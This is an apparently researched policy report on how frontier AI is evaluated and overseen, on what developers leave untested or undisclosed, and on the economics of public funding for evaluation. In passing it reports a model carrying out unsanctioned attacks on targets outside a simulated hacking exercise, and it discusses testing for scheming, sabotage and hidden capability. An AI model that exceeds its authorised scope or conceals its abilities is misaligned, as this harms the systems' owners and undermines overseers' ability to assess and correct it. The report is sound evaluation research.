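# Where Public Bodies Should Take Up Frontier AI Evaluation and Oversight

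## What does evaluating and overseeing frontier AI involve, and who does it now?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems that companies build on them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes models no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general benchmarks, so the group changes as the best models improve. A few developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, train such models and offer them to others. The models write software, answer medical questions and look for weaknesses in computer networks. Nobody can work out from a model's design how it will respond to every new request, so people have to test it. For the most part, developers test their own models.

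The terms evaluation, audit and verification are often confused. An evaluation is a systematic test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or what effects it has. It is first-party if the developer runs it and third-party if anyone else does. An audit is an outsider's check of a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard. The auditor may rerun some tests, but also reads internal documents, interviews staff and checks whether the company followed its own safety policy. Brundage and colleagues use verification to mean confirming one specific claim, such as how much computing power went into a training run.

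Oversight means setting requirements for developers, checking that they meet them and acting when they do not. Of the three activities, only oversight includes the power to compel developers. An evaluator may find that a model can help with a chemical weapon, but someone else has to decide whether the model goes on sale.

### The organisations

Developers have their own testing teams and usually report some results in a system card, a document that describes a new model's properties and risks. There is also a small group of private evaluators. METR tests how far models can carry out long tasks on their own, and Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour. Brundage and colleagues class both as non-profits. Other evaluators, such as SecureBio and Irregular, each focus on a particular kind of risk.

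In the UK government, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models, researches safeguards and makes grants to outside researchers. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It describes its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the standards agency NIST. Until 2026 it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name follows President Trump's decision to call the technology "super intelligence", reported in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*,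 the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified tests of risks to national security and helps industry write voluntary standards. Unusually for a testing body, it must also defend US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

Unlike the safety institutes, the European Commission's AI Office is a regulator. It can request information from developers and impose sanctions under the EU AI Act. *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, pointed out this difference when most of these bodies were new. A later essay on the same site, *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, counts eleven jurisdictions with a safety institute or a similar body.

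### One model from training to use

Training sets a model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determine its output. During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, which its staff can test to see how the model's abilities grow. Outsiders rarely see a model this early. Security already matters at this stage because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without any of the protections the developer adds later.

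The developer then trains the model further to follow instructions and refuse some requests, and adds safeguards such as classifiers, which are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Most of the testing happens at this stage. Staff measure dangerous capabilities, such as skill in hacking or biological knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. They also study propensities, meaning what the model tends to do when it has a choice, and attack the safeguards to see whether they hold. A developer may also use the model internally before releasing it to customers, or without ever selling it, so harm can begin before the launch that most outside tests focus on.

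Third-party evaluators usually become involved near the end of a model's development. Brundage and colleagues report that these evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks with a model and often get only days, while certification in aviation or nuclear safety takes months.

An AI system keeps changing after release. The developer edits its standing instructions, relaxes a filter, connects a new tool or substitutes a compressed version of the model when demand is high, so a finding from before launch may no longer hold. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* argues for testing throughout a system's life because laboratory results can differ from performance in the world. Some things also become visible only in use, such as what criminals do with a model, which failures customers run into and what happens to people who come to depend on it emotionally. Public bodies have begun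 to work both before and after release. The agreements that CAISSI, then still CAISI, signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026 cover tests before deployment and assessments after it, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

### Levels of access

What an evaluator can learn depends heavily on the access the developer gives. The usual scale of access has three levels, and Brundage and colleagues add a category for material outside the model.

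| Level | What the evaluator can use |
| --- | --- |
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only: send a request, read the answer |
| Grey-box | Black-box access plus a partial view of the workings, such as the model's written intermediate reasoning (its chain of thought), the probabilities behind each word, or some activations (the values that it computes on the way to an answer) |
| White-box | Grey-box access plus all activations, the weights and the architecture |
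| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, logs, internal documents, and versions of the model that do not refuse requests |

An evaluator testing whether a model can break into a company's network may have only black-box access to the public product. If the model declines the task, the evaluator cannot tell whether it is unable to do it or is refusing. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that guardrails can cause this problem, and that limits on the number of requests can leave too few results for sound statistics. Seeing the model's chain of thought helps because it can show that the model knows how to proceed but is holding back. Access to a version of the model that does not refuse requests helps more. White-box access lets researchers examine the model's computation directly, so they depend less on what the model writes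 about itself.

The boundaries between these types of access are not quite settled. *Expanding External Access* puts fine-tuning (training a model further on the evaluator's own data) under grey-box access, while Brundage and colleagues put it outside the box. Asking what an evaluator received is therefore safer than relying on the label. Most evaluators get black-box access. METR and Apollo Research have run deeper pilots, and the British and American institutes have run tests. For these, Brundage and colleagues could list, as of January 2026, chain of thought, versions without refusals, some internal documents, private assurances from the companies and a single staff interview.

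### The eight functions

Evaluating and overseeing frontier AI involves eight functions, which require different skills and different kinds of authority. Different people currently perform them, where anyone does.

1. Deciding what risk is acceptable and acting on results. Somebody has to fix the point at which a model is too dangerous to release, and then hold to it. Developers have tied their own release decisions to capability thresholds that they set themselves, as Dave, Truong and colleagues note in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026).

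2. Building test methods and test sets. AISI's Zero Energy is a simulated company network in which a model starts with no login and must win control of the research division's Windows machines. AISI built it with the help of SpecterOps, an American security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review the design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The work took five months. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, then solved the range the first time that AISI used it, as told in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI also disclosed that a misconfigured router had given the models a better starting position than it intended. Good tests are slow to make, easy to get slightly wrong, and can stop being hard very quickly.

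3. Testing for dangerous capabilities before release. The aim is to learn what a model could do in the hands of someone determined to misuse it. CAISSI's tests of cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical-weapons risks belong here, and its agreements with developers give it models to test before the public has them.

4. Testing behaviour and safeguards with access to internals. Here the evaluator asks what a model does when nobody has requested harm, and whether the protections around it work. Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI set it a simulated hacking exercise and recorded whether it attacked targets outside the exercise. It did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Other language models simulated the whole environment, so no real system came to harm. AISI ran the test with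 the model's cyber classifiers off, in order to see what the model attempts when nothing blocks it. An ordinary customer has no such option, though this is still well short of white-box access.

5. Auditing a developer's governance and security. Anthropic asked METR to review its report on the risk of sabotage by two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR examined the method and the evidence, including test results and descriptions of the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues count this among the first frontier AI audits, at the lowest of the four levels of assurance that they define. It still centred on the models, and they knew of no outside assessment of any developer's safety culture. More may follow, since the companies that joined the White House accord of autumn 2026 agreed to work with "independent auditors", as Hindustan Times reported. The accord is voluntary.

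6. Tracking effects on society. AISI has run large experiments on how conversational AI persuades people, and published them in the journal *Science*. Persuasion is a convenient case, because researchers can measure it in one sitting. Slower changes, such as the loss of skills among people who hand their analysis to AI, or the transformation of an economy, do not trace back to one company's decisions, and Brundage and colleagues leave them outside the scope of their audits for roughly that reason.

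7. Collecting and investigating incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, logs harms and failures involving AI. Cataloguing is only part of the job. The slides of a workshop in May 2026, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), separate the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments from the formal notice that a company sends to a designated authority after a qualifying event, and both of these from the response. NIST has since announced key practices from CAISSI on readiness for incidents during training and evaluation, a period when the public would not otherwise hear of them.

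8. Checking the evaluators. An evaluator that sells services to the developer it tests has a reason to go easy. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of third-party evaluators, has proposed minimum conditions for independent work, which Dave and colleagues summarise as covering access to models, pay that depends on the outcome, and recusal. Brundage and colleagues want something stronger, an "auditor of auditors" on the pattern of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that body in 2002 to set standards for the firms that audit listed companies, inspect them and discipline them.

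### Paying, performing, requiring

A public body can pay for any of these functions, perform them with its own staff, or require others to perform them and supervise how they do so.

AISI's grants pay outside researchers to do the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* would extend this approach. It proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a federally funded research and development centre for AI, which would be funded mainly by the federal government but run by a university, a non-profit or a company. The state can also evaluate models itself, as it did when AISI's own staff put GPT-6 Astra through a simulation. The EU AI Act instead requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them under standardised protocols at their own expense, and the AI Office checks on the developers.

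Any of the three can occur without the others. CAISSI tests models but depends on voluntary agreements for access to them. A legislature could require an audit that a private firm performs and the developer pays for, as most countries do with company accounts. Mixtures are also common. Zero Energy, for example, is a public test that a government institute built with a private company's help.

The distinction matters because a good argument for one kind of public role is often a poor argument for another. If nobody will pay to follow AI's effects on employment over ten years, that is a case for public money, but it doesn't settle whether civil servants or university economists should collect the data. *AI Safety Institutes* argues that some national-security evaluations need government bodies with authority to handle sensitive information. If so, a grant to an outside laboratory without clearance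 would not be enough. Where a developer refuses to give outsiders access, neither a grant nor a public laboratory helps much, and only a legal requirement will secure it.

Arguments against a state role need the same care. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors to government ones, partly because private firms can pay higher salaries and grow faster, and partly to avoid politically motivated investigations. But they also want government to set standards, enforce them and give final approval to the rules that auditors follow. They object to government carrying out the audits itself, which is compatible with a great deal of public supervision. Deciding whether a public body should "take up" a function therefore means asking separately whether it should fund the work, whether it should do the work and whether it should have the power to require it. The answers may well differ for the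 same function.

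## Which parts do private developers leave undone?

Developers run most of the tests, so the case for a public role in evaluation depends on what they leave undone, which is hard to establish from public documents. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, describes a manual check of the model cards of 14 widely used image and video generators. (A model card resembles a system card but covers a single model.) Several generators, including Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma, had no card. Google's Imagen 4 and Veo 3.1 had cards, but these listed no test for child safety, explicit content or child abuse material. Only OpenAI's cards for its two Sora video models had sections on the subject. Because the check covered only public documents, it cannot show whether the other companies skipped such tests or ran them without publishing the results.

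A gap like this has four possible explanations. The developer may never have done the work. It may have done the work, or already have the facts, but not disclosed them. It may have published a result that outsiders cannot rely on because the tester has a stake in the answer. Or it may have been unable to do the work because it lacked classified information or access to its rivals' models. Each explanation points to a different remedy. For instance, a disclosure rule can require a company to release its records, but it does not make the company a more reliable judge of its own product.

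### What developers already do

Developers do test their models before releasing them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 points of disclosure about their flagship models as of May 2025. Two members of the team scored every point separately and agreed 89% of the time, and the companies could then contest their scores. Twelve of the 13 had published the results of capability tests, and eight had described how they protect a model's weights from theft. IBM scored 95 out of 100, the highest mark in the index's three editions.

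The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a more recent source on dangerous capabilities. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts used it to grade them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ for risk assessment. The experts credited all three with documenting their tests, including tests of versions that do not refuse requests, using outside testers, and rewarding people who report flaws. Two experts thought OpenAI covered the widest range of risks. Another praised Anthropic's tests of whether a model can carry out AI research on its own and whether it pursues hidden aims ("scheming").

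The other six companies did much worse on risk assessment. Meta received a D+ and xAI a D-, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed. A single average for private developers would hide this spread. A rule that the leading companies already meet could still substantially change what the others do.

The institute's overall grades need some care because a company can lose marks for disagreeing about policy. One of the 37 indicators is whether the company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. That indicator counts toward the grade for information sharing and does not affect the grade for risk assessment.

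### Social impact

The broadest evidence on what developers omit concerns effects on people and the environment. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) covers 186 reports that developers issued when releasing a model and 248 later sources. Of the later sources, 211 came wholly from third parties, 17 wholly from developers, and 20 from developers who tested other organisations' models alongside their own. The models date back to 2018 and include some from universities, non-profits and governments, so not all of them count as frontier AI.

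The team scored the sources on seven dimensions of social impact. A source scores 0 if it reports no evaluation and 1 if it mentions one only vaguely, for example by stating that the developer checks for bias. It scores 2 if it gives a concrete result but too little about the method, and 3 if it gives enough detail for a reader to understand the result in context. For money and energy, which have no test in the ordinary sense, the team gave credit for facts such as the hardware used.

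The table shows average scores for the release reports. Each is the mean of the quarterly averages published by Reuel and colleagues, weighted by the number of models in each quarter. The sample has 17 models from 2022 and 47 from the first three quarters of 2025.

| Dimension | What it covers | 2022 | 2025 | All 186 reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bias and representational harm | Stereotypes and harmful associations | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
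| Sensitive content | Hate speech, violence, culturally offensive material | 1.12 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Disparate performance | Worse results for some groups of people | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Environmental cost | Energy use and carbon emissions | 1.71 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| Privacy | Memorised or leaked personal data | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Financial cost | Cost of training, running and maintaining the model | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
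| Data and moderation labour | Pay and conditions of people who label data and screen content | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

Across the whole sample, the average score on every dimension is below the level for a vague mention. Environmental reporting fell furthest, from the best-covered subject in 2022 to one of the worst. Labour was never well covered and appears in only 8% of the release reports.

Newer companies may have had different reporting habits from the start, which could explain part of the decline, so the researchers also compared successive models from the same developer. Meta reported on bias in some detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned it only vaguely for its latest release in the sample. Google and Anthropic showed similar declines. Reporting partly recovered in the third quarter of 2025, when the average for bias rose to 1.09 and for sensitive content to 1.36, though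 only 11 models came out in that quarter.

Third parties reported in much more detail than developers did. Reuel and colleagues give average scores of 2.64 for third-party sources and 0.77 for first-party ones. (The second figure seems to include developers' later publications, as the release reports alone average about 0.56.) The difference appeared in all seven dimensions in a statistical model that controlled for the year, the type of organisation and whether the weights were public. The odds of a higher score were about nine to a hundred times lower for first-party sources.

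Some of this difference comes from how the team searched. It looked for third-party papers by subject, so it included a paper on bias because the paper measured bias, but it included release reports whether or not they measured anything. The scores also describe how fully a source reports a test, so a detailed account of a poor test could still earn a 3. Even so, the comparison shows that outsiders can study bias, offensive content and unequal performance in depth without much help from the developer.

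In September 2025 the team interviewed ten people from organisations that build models. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Offensive content gets attention because companies already treat it as a threat to their reputation. The same interviewee said the company played down bias in the current political climate. Another thought companies had stopped publishing environmental figures to avoid looking bad. Ten interviews cannot show how common such reasoning is, but the environmental record is consistent with it. Developers were able to report these figures in 2022, and nothing suggests that measuring them has since become impossible.

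Privacy and labour seem to be a different problem, because reliable methods for evaluating them hardly exist. One interviewee described designing new ones as extremely time-consuming, so even a willing developer would have difficulty filling those two rows of the table.

Reporting was weakest for models built by government bodies, which averaged 0.36, compared with 0.56 for companies and non-profits and 0.77 for universities. The differences between sectors were small and inconsistent, but they give no reason to expect public ownership alone to bring fuller reporting.

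### Facts that only the developer has

Reuel and colleagues single out data provenance, moderation labour, costs and infrastructure as matters on which only developers can report with authority. An outsider can test a model for bias by asking it questions and comparing the answers, but this method cannot reveal how many people labelled the training data, in which countries they worked or what they earned. Nor can an outsider reliably find out where the data came from, how much computing power the training used or what it cost.

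Little of this reaches the public, according to the transparency index. The 13 companies scored an average of 15% on disclosing the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, and eight scored zero. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells models to businesses, disclosed the computing power, energy and water used in the final training run, and only those two said what their models cost. IBM estimated $10 million for its Granite 3 8B model, including $4 million for processing data, and Writer gave a figure of $7–8 million. Ten companies disclosed none of the main facts about environmental impact.

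If the questions in a developer's published tests were in the training data, a model may score well by repeating memorized answers. Only someone who can search the training data can measure this overlap, and none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed it.

The average score on the index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the index, says on its web page *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) that the team updated its indicators that year and made several of them stricter. The number of companies that agreed to submit their own reports also fell from 14 to seven, and Wan and colleagues had to search public sources for information on the remaining six.

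AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, is a better example of withdrawal. In 2024 it disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model, but in 2025 it did not. The facts existed, and the company had shown that it could publish them.

The variation between companies supports the same point. IBM earned every point for disclosing the resources that went into its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency depends largely on the priority each company gives it. That seems right but incomplete, because IBM sells mainly to other businesses and may have less to lose from openness than a company defending against copyright suits or protecting a technical lead.

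A company's rank also depends on the topic. AI21 Labs came third on the transparency index with 66 points, but averaged only 0.29 for social impact in the study by Reuel and colleagues. Anthropic had the best overall grade from the Future of Life Institute, but averaged 0.51 on social impact, well behind Google's 1.30. A developer can disclose a lot about weapons risks and almost nothing about energy, so its overall reputation for openness is a poor guide to what any one report will contain.

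Some of the missing facts are also outside the developer's control. An interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that certain providers of computing power would not reveal even a data centre's postal code, which makes it hard to work out the environmental impact of the energy used. IBM and Writer reported to the transparency index that they lack information about how much their customers use the models, and for what. A duty on developers alone would not cover these facts, because the cloud provider or the business customer holds them.

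### Tests that developers have not run

A human uplift trial is a controlled experiment on whether access to an AI model makes people better at something harmful. The comparison matters because a model may correctly answer every question about a laboratory method and still be little help to a beginner at the bench. A model that answers poorly could also be a lot of help if it is good at spotting the beginner's mistakes. According to the Future of Life Institute, none of the nine companies had run such a trial on the flagship model that the index assessed. One reviewer considered the omission a serious threat.

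Companies' internal use of their models also gets little testing. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside tests related to internal use, and it said that some of the testing finished only after a period of broad use by staff. The institute concluded that this early period remained largely unassessed.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, make a similar point about third parties, who have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release. Several chief executives have since committed to hosting embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get much the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee. Charnock and colleagues recommend that these assessments first examine how the company monitors its internal agents, what security controls and permissions apply to them, and whether the model's aims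 match its developer's. These are recommendations for future work, and a commitment to host evaluators should not count as an evaluation.

The institute drew on public documents and on a survey that only five of the nine companies answered, so it may have missed an unpublished uplift trial. It is often hard for outsiders to tell whether work was not done or just not disclosed. The transparency index has the same problem. Wan and colleagues found that only four of 13 companies had both tested for risks before release and reported the results on release. Google was not among the four, although it published biological test results for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

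### Results from a tester with a stake

A developer loses money if it finds its new model too dangerous to sell. Outsiders therefore have a reason to want either an independent test or enough detail to check the developer's own test, even though its findings may be correct.

Outside organisations run a minority of the evaluations that developers cite in their system cards. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it maps, 68% were internal, leaving an average of about two outside evaluations per card. The same evaluators recur across developers, and some take money from the developers whose models they help to evaluate. The evaluators' funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate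 and government sources, and is more concentrated than would be expected by chance.

The mapping covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. It would miss a confidential test by a government institute, for example, which would make outside testing look scarcer than it is. It would also miss an unannounced grant from a developer, which would make the testing look more independent than it is. A count is also a poor measure of effort, since a short multiple-choice test takes far less work than several weeks of attacks on a model's safeguards.

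Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute also found that almost no company obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered to pay their outside testers, which the institute treated as a limit on independence. Payment alone is weak evidence of bias, because someone has to pay for the work. A greater concern is that some other companies said little about whether their testers were free to publish.

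Several people have checked whether developers' reports on dangerous capabilities support their conclusions. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the tracking site AI Lab Watch, argued in June 2025 that those from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly did not. His main complaints, in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, were that the companies seldom explain why a given result indicates safety and that they do too little to draw out a model's full ability, which makes the model look weaker than it is. Drawing out that ability, which researchers call elicitation, includes giving the model better instructions, useful tools and repeated attempts.

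In a related post, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, Stein-Perlman gives OpenAI's o3 as an example. OpenAI said that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats but could not yet do so. It reported four biology tests. The model did so well on the first that the test was nearly useless for measuring further progress, and it matched or beat human experts on the others. OpenAI did not explain how it reached its conclusion from these scores, or what score would have changed it. Anthropic claimed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not do software tasks of two to eight hours, but Stein-Perlman thought that poor elicitation had held the model back on at least one of the tests.

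This is one critic's judgement, but a more systematic check found some of the same weaknesses. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. For most of the tests, two of the three researchers separately assessed the report against each item. The group then settled disagreements together and sent the results to the companies for comment.

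Of the 23 applicable criteria, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports, including eight that were met in full. No report met the other seven. None gave a sample question, described the elicitation in full or set out concrete conditions that would have shown its conclusion to be wrong. The last omission is very close to Stein-Perlman's complaint about o3. The reports met fewer criteria on individual tests than the combined figure suggests. The report for Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most five of 19 criteria on any one test, and the one for Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23.

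Missing details can change what a result appears to mean. OpenAI tested o3 on questions about faulty virology experiments, using a version of the test with one correct choice per question. The model scored 59%, the same as its predecessor, o1. SecureBio, which created the test, later gave both models its recommended version, where the test-taker must find every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format may have hidden real progress in a dangerous field.

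Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved somewhat. Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts and found that the model had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of the human scores came from a harder version of the test, so that comparison is unfair to the humans. Google DeepMind's figures were not false, but without the human scores readers could not tell how much they mattered.

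Even a low score may not be reassuring. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) points out that readers may be unable to tell whether the model lacked the ability or scored low because of weak elicitation or its safeguards.

Reed and colleagues examined only three reports, all from spring 2025, and chose them because they were comparatively detailed. The companies have since replaced the models those reports describe. The study also assesses the reporting rather than the tests themselves, and a careful test can have a sparse write-up. The companies deserve credit for publishing enough detail for others to criticise. OpenAI, for instance, clearly explained how it had altered another of its biology tests to make it harder to answer by guessing from a list of choices.

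Developers have since changed their safety argument, as Stein-Perlman describes in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities, and might substantially help extremists, though not states, to make bioweapons. The companies therefore based their case for safety on blocking harmful output and preventing theft of the weights. This does not prove that he was right about the earlier models, since the newer ones may just have been more capable. But it does mean that the most important evidence is now whether these protections work. Only three of the 13 companies on the 2025 transparency index, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI, had disclosed tests of how well their protections worked, and none had disclosed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests.

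Similar doubts may apply to tests of what a model tends to do unprompted. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considers current alignment assessments less reliable than they appear in system cards.

### Tests that a developer cannot run

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a policy paper from the Oxford Martin School, treats conflicts of interest and the need for particular information as separate problems. The distinction is useful because even an honest developer with excellent staff would lack the information to run certain tests.

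The OECD essay on safety institutes argues that some national-security tests need government bodies. The practical reason is that developers cannot judge some of a model's answers without classified knowledge. Suppose a model proposes a change to the design of a nuclear weapon. The people who know whether the change would work hold security clearances and are not allowed to tell the company. The company's own scientists can compare the proposal with published physics, but they cannot tell how close it comes to a state secret, and they may not even recognise which of the model's answers should worry them.

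Developers also have limited access to rival models. Any company can buy access to a competitor's public product and test it, but it normally cannot get the competitor's unreleased model, a version that does not refuse requests, or records of what that model did inside the competitor's network. A developer that finds a worrying tendency in its own system therefore has trouble telling whether the problem is specific to that system or common across the industry.

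Published results are a poor substitute for direct comparison. In the reports that Reed and colleagues studied, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all used versions of the same SecureBio virology test, but only Google DeepMind gave the margin of error, and only the other two gave the human scores.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) found the same difficulty on a much larger scale in *Evaluation Cards*, which assembled about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than the chosen threshold of 5% slightly over half the time. Honest testers can get different figures by using different settings, but readers seldom know the settings, because 96.5% of the results lacked at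 least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. In matched reports on the same results, third parties supplied 16.6% of those details and developers supplied none.

A single tester, which need not be a government, could run the same test under the same conditions on every developer's models. A few private evaluators appear in many system cards, which suggests that some of them already see models from competing companies. But they need each developer's consent, and a developer that expects to compare badly can refuse. Comparing rivals therefore mainly requires someone with the power to make every developer take part. When a test depends on classified information, a government has reason to run it itself or closely supervise the laboratory that does, because a private laboratory can employ cleared staff but only the state decides which secrets they see.

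None of the indices measures this last kind of gap, because they score what companies publish, and no company can publish results from a test it was not in a position to run.

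## Why would private actors supply too little evaluation?

Developers publish scores for what their models can do but disclose far less about energy use, hired labour and harm to outsiders. Economists would suspect a more lasting cause than carelessness, which better managers could fix. Over the past century, they have identified several reasons why a market can supply too little of something that people value at more than its cost. Each reason applies better to some kinds of evaluation than to others, and the remedies differ.

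### Who gains from a test set

The economist Paul Samuelson gave the modern definition of a public good in 1954. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, he meant a good that everyone enjoys in common because one person's use takes nothing away from anyone else's. A few years later, Richard Musgrave added a second criterion, whether the owner can keep people from using the good. The two criteria give four types of goods.

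| | Use leaves less for others | Use leaves as much for others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner can exclude people | Private good (food, clothes) | Club good (a film in a cinema) |
| Owner cannot exclude people | Common resource (fish stocks) | Public good (national defence) |

An invented example shows why the type matters. Suppose that a set of test questions costs 10 to write and that five developers would each gain 3 from it, because it would show them where their models fail paying customers. No developer would spend 10 alone to gain 3. Together the five would gain 15, so if they form a club and each pays 2, each is better off by 1.

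The club depends on its members being able to keep the questions from anyone who has not paid. A developer that stays out then loses a benefit worth 3, so it joins. If the questions are open to all, each developer does best when the other four pay. Four can still fund the test set at 2.5 each, while the fifth gets the same benefit for free. But if a second developer holds out, the remaining three would have to pay 3.33 each, more than the test set is worth to them, and nobody builds it. A contract that binds only if all five sign would solve this, and five companies can probably negotiate one.

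Now suppose the questions test whether a model would help someone poison a water supply. The developers have less to gain, say 4 between them, mostly from avoiding a scandal, while the public would gain 40. The total of 44 is more than four times the cost, but the club would spend 10 to gain 4, and no contract among its members can change that. The public's 40 is made up of tiny gains to millions of people, who would all be safer whether or not they had paid.

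The first test set is a club good, and private money is enough to build it. A club could also keep the second one secret, but the protection that comes from using it is a public good, which the developers cannot charge for. An hour of a virologist's time is a private good, because once one evaluator buys it, no other can use it.

Samuelson also worked out how much of a public good to produce. With an ordinary good, each buyer goes on buying until the next unit is worth no more than its price. Because a public good serves everyone at once, the efficient amount is the one at which the value of the next unit, added up over all n people, equals its cost:

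marginal benefit to person 1 + marginal benefit to person 2 + … + marginal benefit to person n = marginal cost

*Public Goods and Private Goods*, a set of university lecture notes, derives this condition for two flatmates choosing the size of their flat. They should add space until the amounts each would pay for a little more add up to what it costs.

Suppose each batch of questions added to the water-supply test costs 10 and finds fewer new problems than the last. The first batch is worth 44 to everyone together, the second 22 and the third 6, so the efficient test set has two batches. The developers value the three batches at only 4, 2 and 1, so they pay for none.

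Nobody can find these values just by asking, because people who expect a bill in proportion to their answer will claim to care less than they do. Samuelson wrote that "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals" (quoted in *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind*, 2017). A government can prevent free riding by taxing everyone, but it still has to estimate the 40, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such estimates are difficult. Samuelson's theory predicts that private actors will build the tests whose benefits stay within a small group and neglect those that protect everybody.

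### Harm to people outside the deal

In *The Economics of Welfare*, the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou distinguished the private net product of an investment, which is what the investor gets from it, from the social net product, which is what everyone gets after subtracting the harm to others. Industrialists are generally interested only in the private net product, so self-interest produces the largest national dividend, roughly the national income, only where the two are the same. Pigou explained that maximizing the dividend requires the last unit of resources to have the same social value in every use.

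One of his examples, which the encyclopedia article *Pigovian tax* summarises, is a factory in a crowded neighbourhood. The neighbours suffer congestion, lost light and poorer health, and the builder pays for none of it. Another is the sale of alcohol, which raises public spending on police and prisons. Economists now call such effects externalities, meaning costs or benefits that fall on people who had no part in the decision.

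In the invented example, the private return on the water-supply test is 4 and the social return is 44. The same gap distorts how developers act on results they already have. A company that delays a launch for another month of testing bears all of the lost sales, but if the delay would prevent an attack on strangers, the company gets only a small part of that benefit. Pigou's theory therefore predicts both a shortage of tests and the release of models at levels of risk that outsiders would refuse, even when everyone believes the results.

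It also suggests a different remedy. Instead of buying the water-supply test with tax money, a government could make the developers pay for the damage their models do. Shifting a little more than 6 of the public's 40 onto the five developers would be enough to make their club build the test. The companies whose products create the danger would then pay for the test instead of taxpayers.

### Knowledge as a product

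An evaluation produces information. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Kenneth Arrow argued that information is hard to sell because it often costs a lot to produce and very little to pass on. Once it exists, the efficient price is close to zero, but a producer who charges nothing cannot recover the cost, and one who charges more keeps out people who could have used it. Arrow concluded that private enterprise pays for research by creating property rights in the results, and that the better this works, the less people use the results.

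Charging for information is difficult in any case, because one buyer can copy it and resell it. Patents give only partial protection, because anyone who uses information reveals some of it, and employees take what they know to their next job. If elaborate tests show that a metal resists high heat, the law could perhaps make everyone who relies on that property pay, but it could hardly charge another inventor who is prompted by the result to examine related metals.

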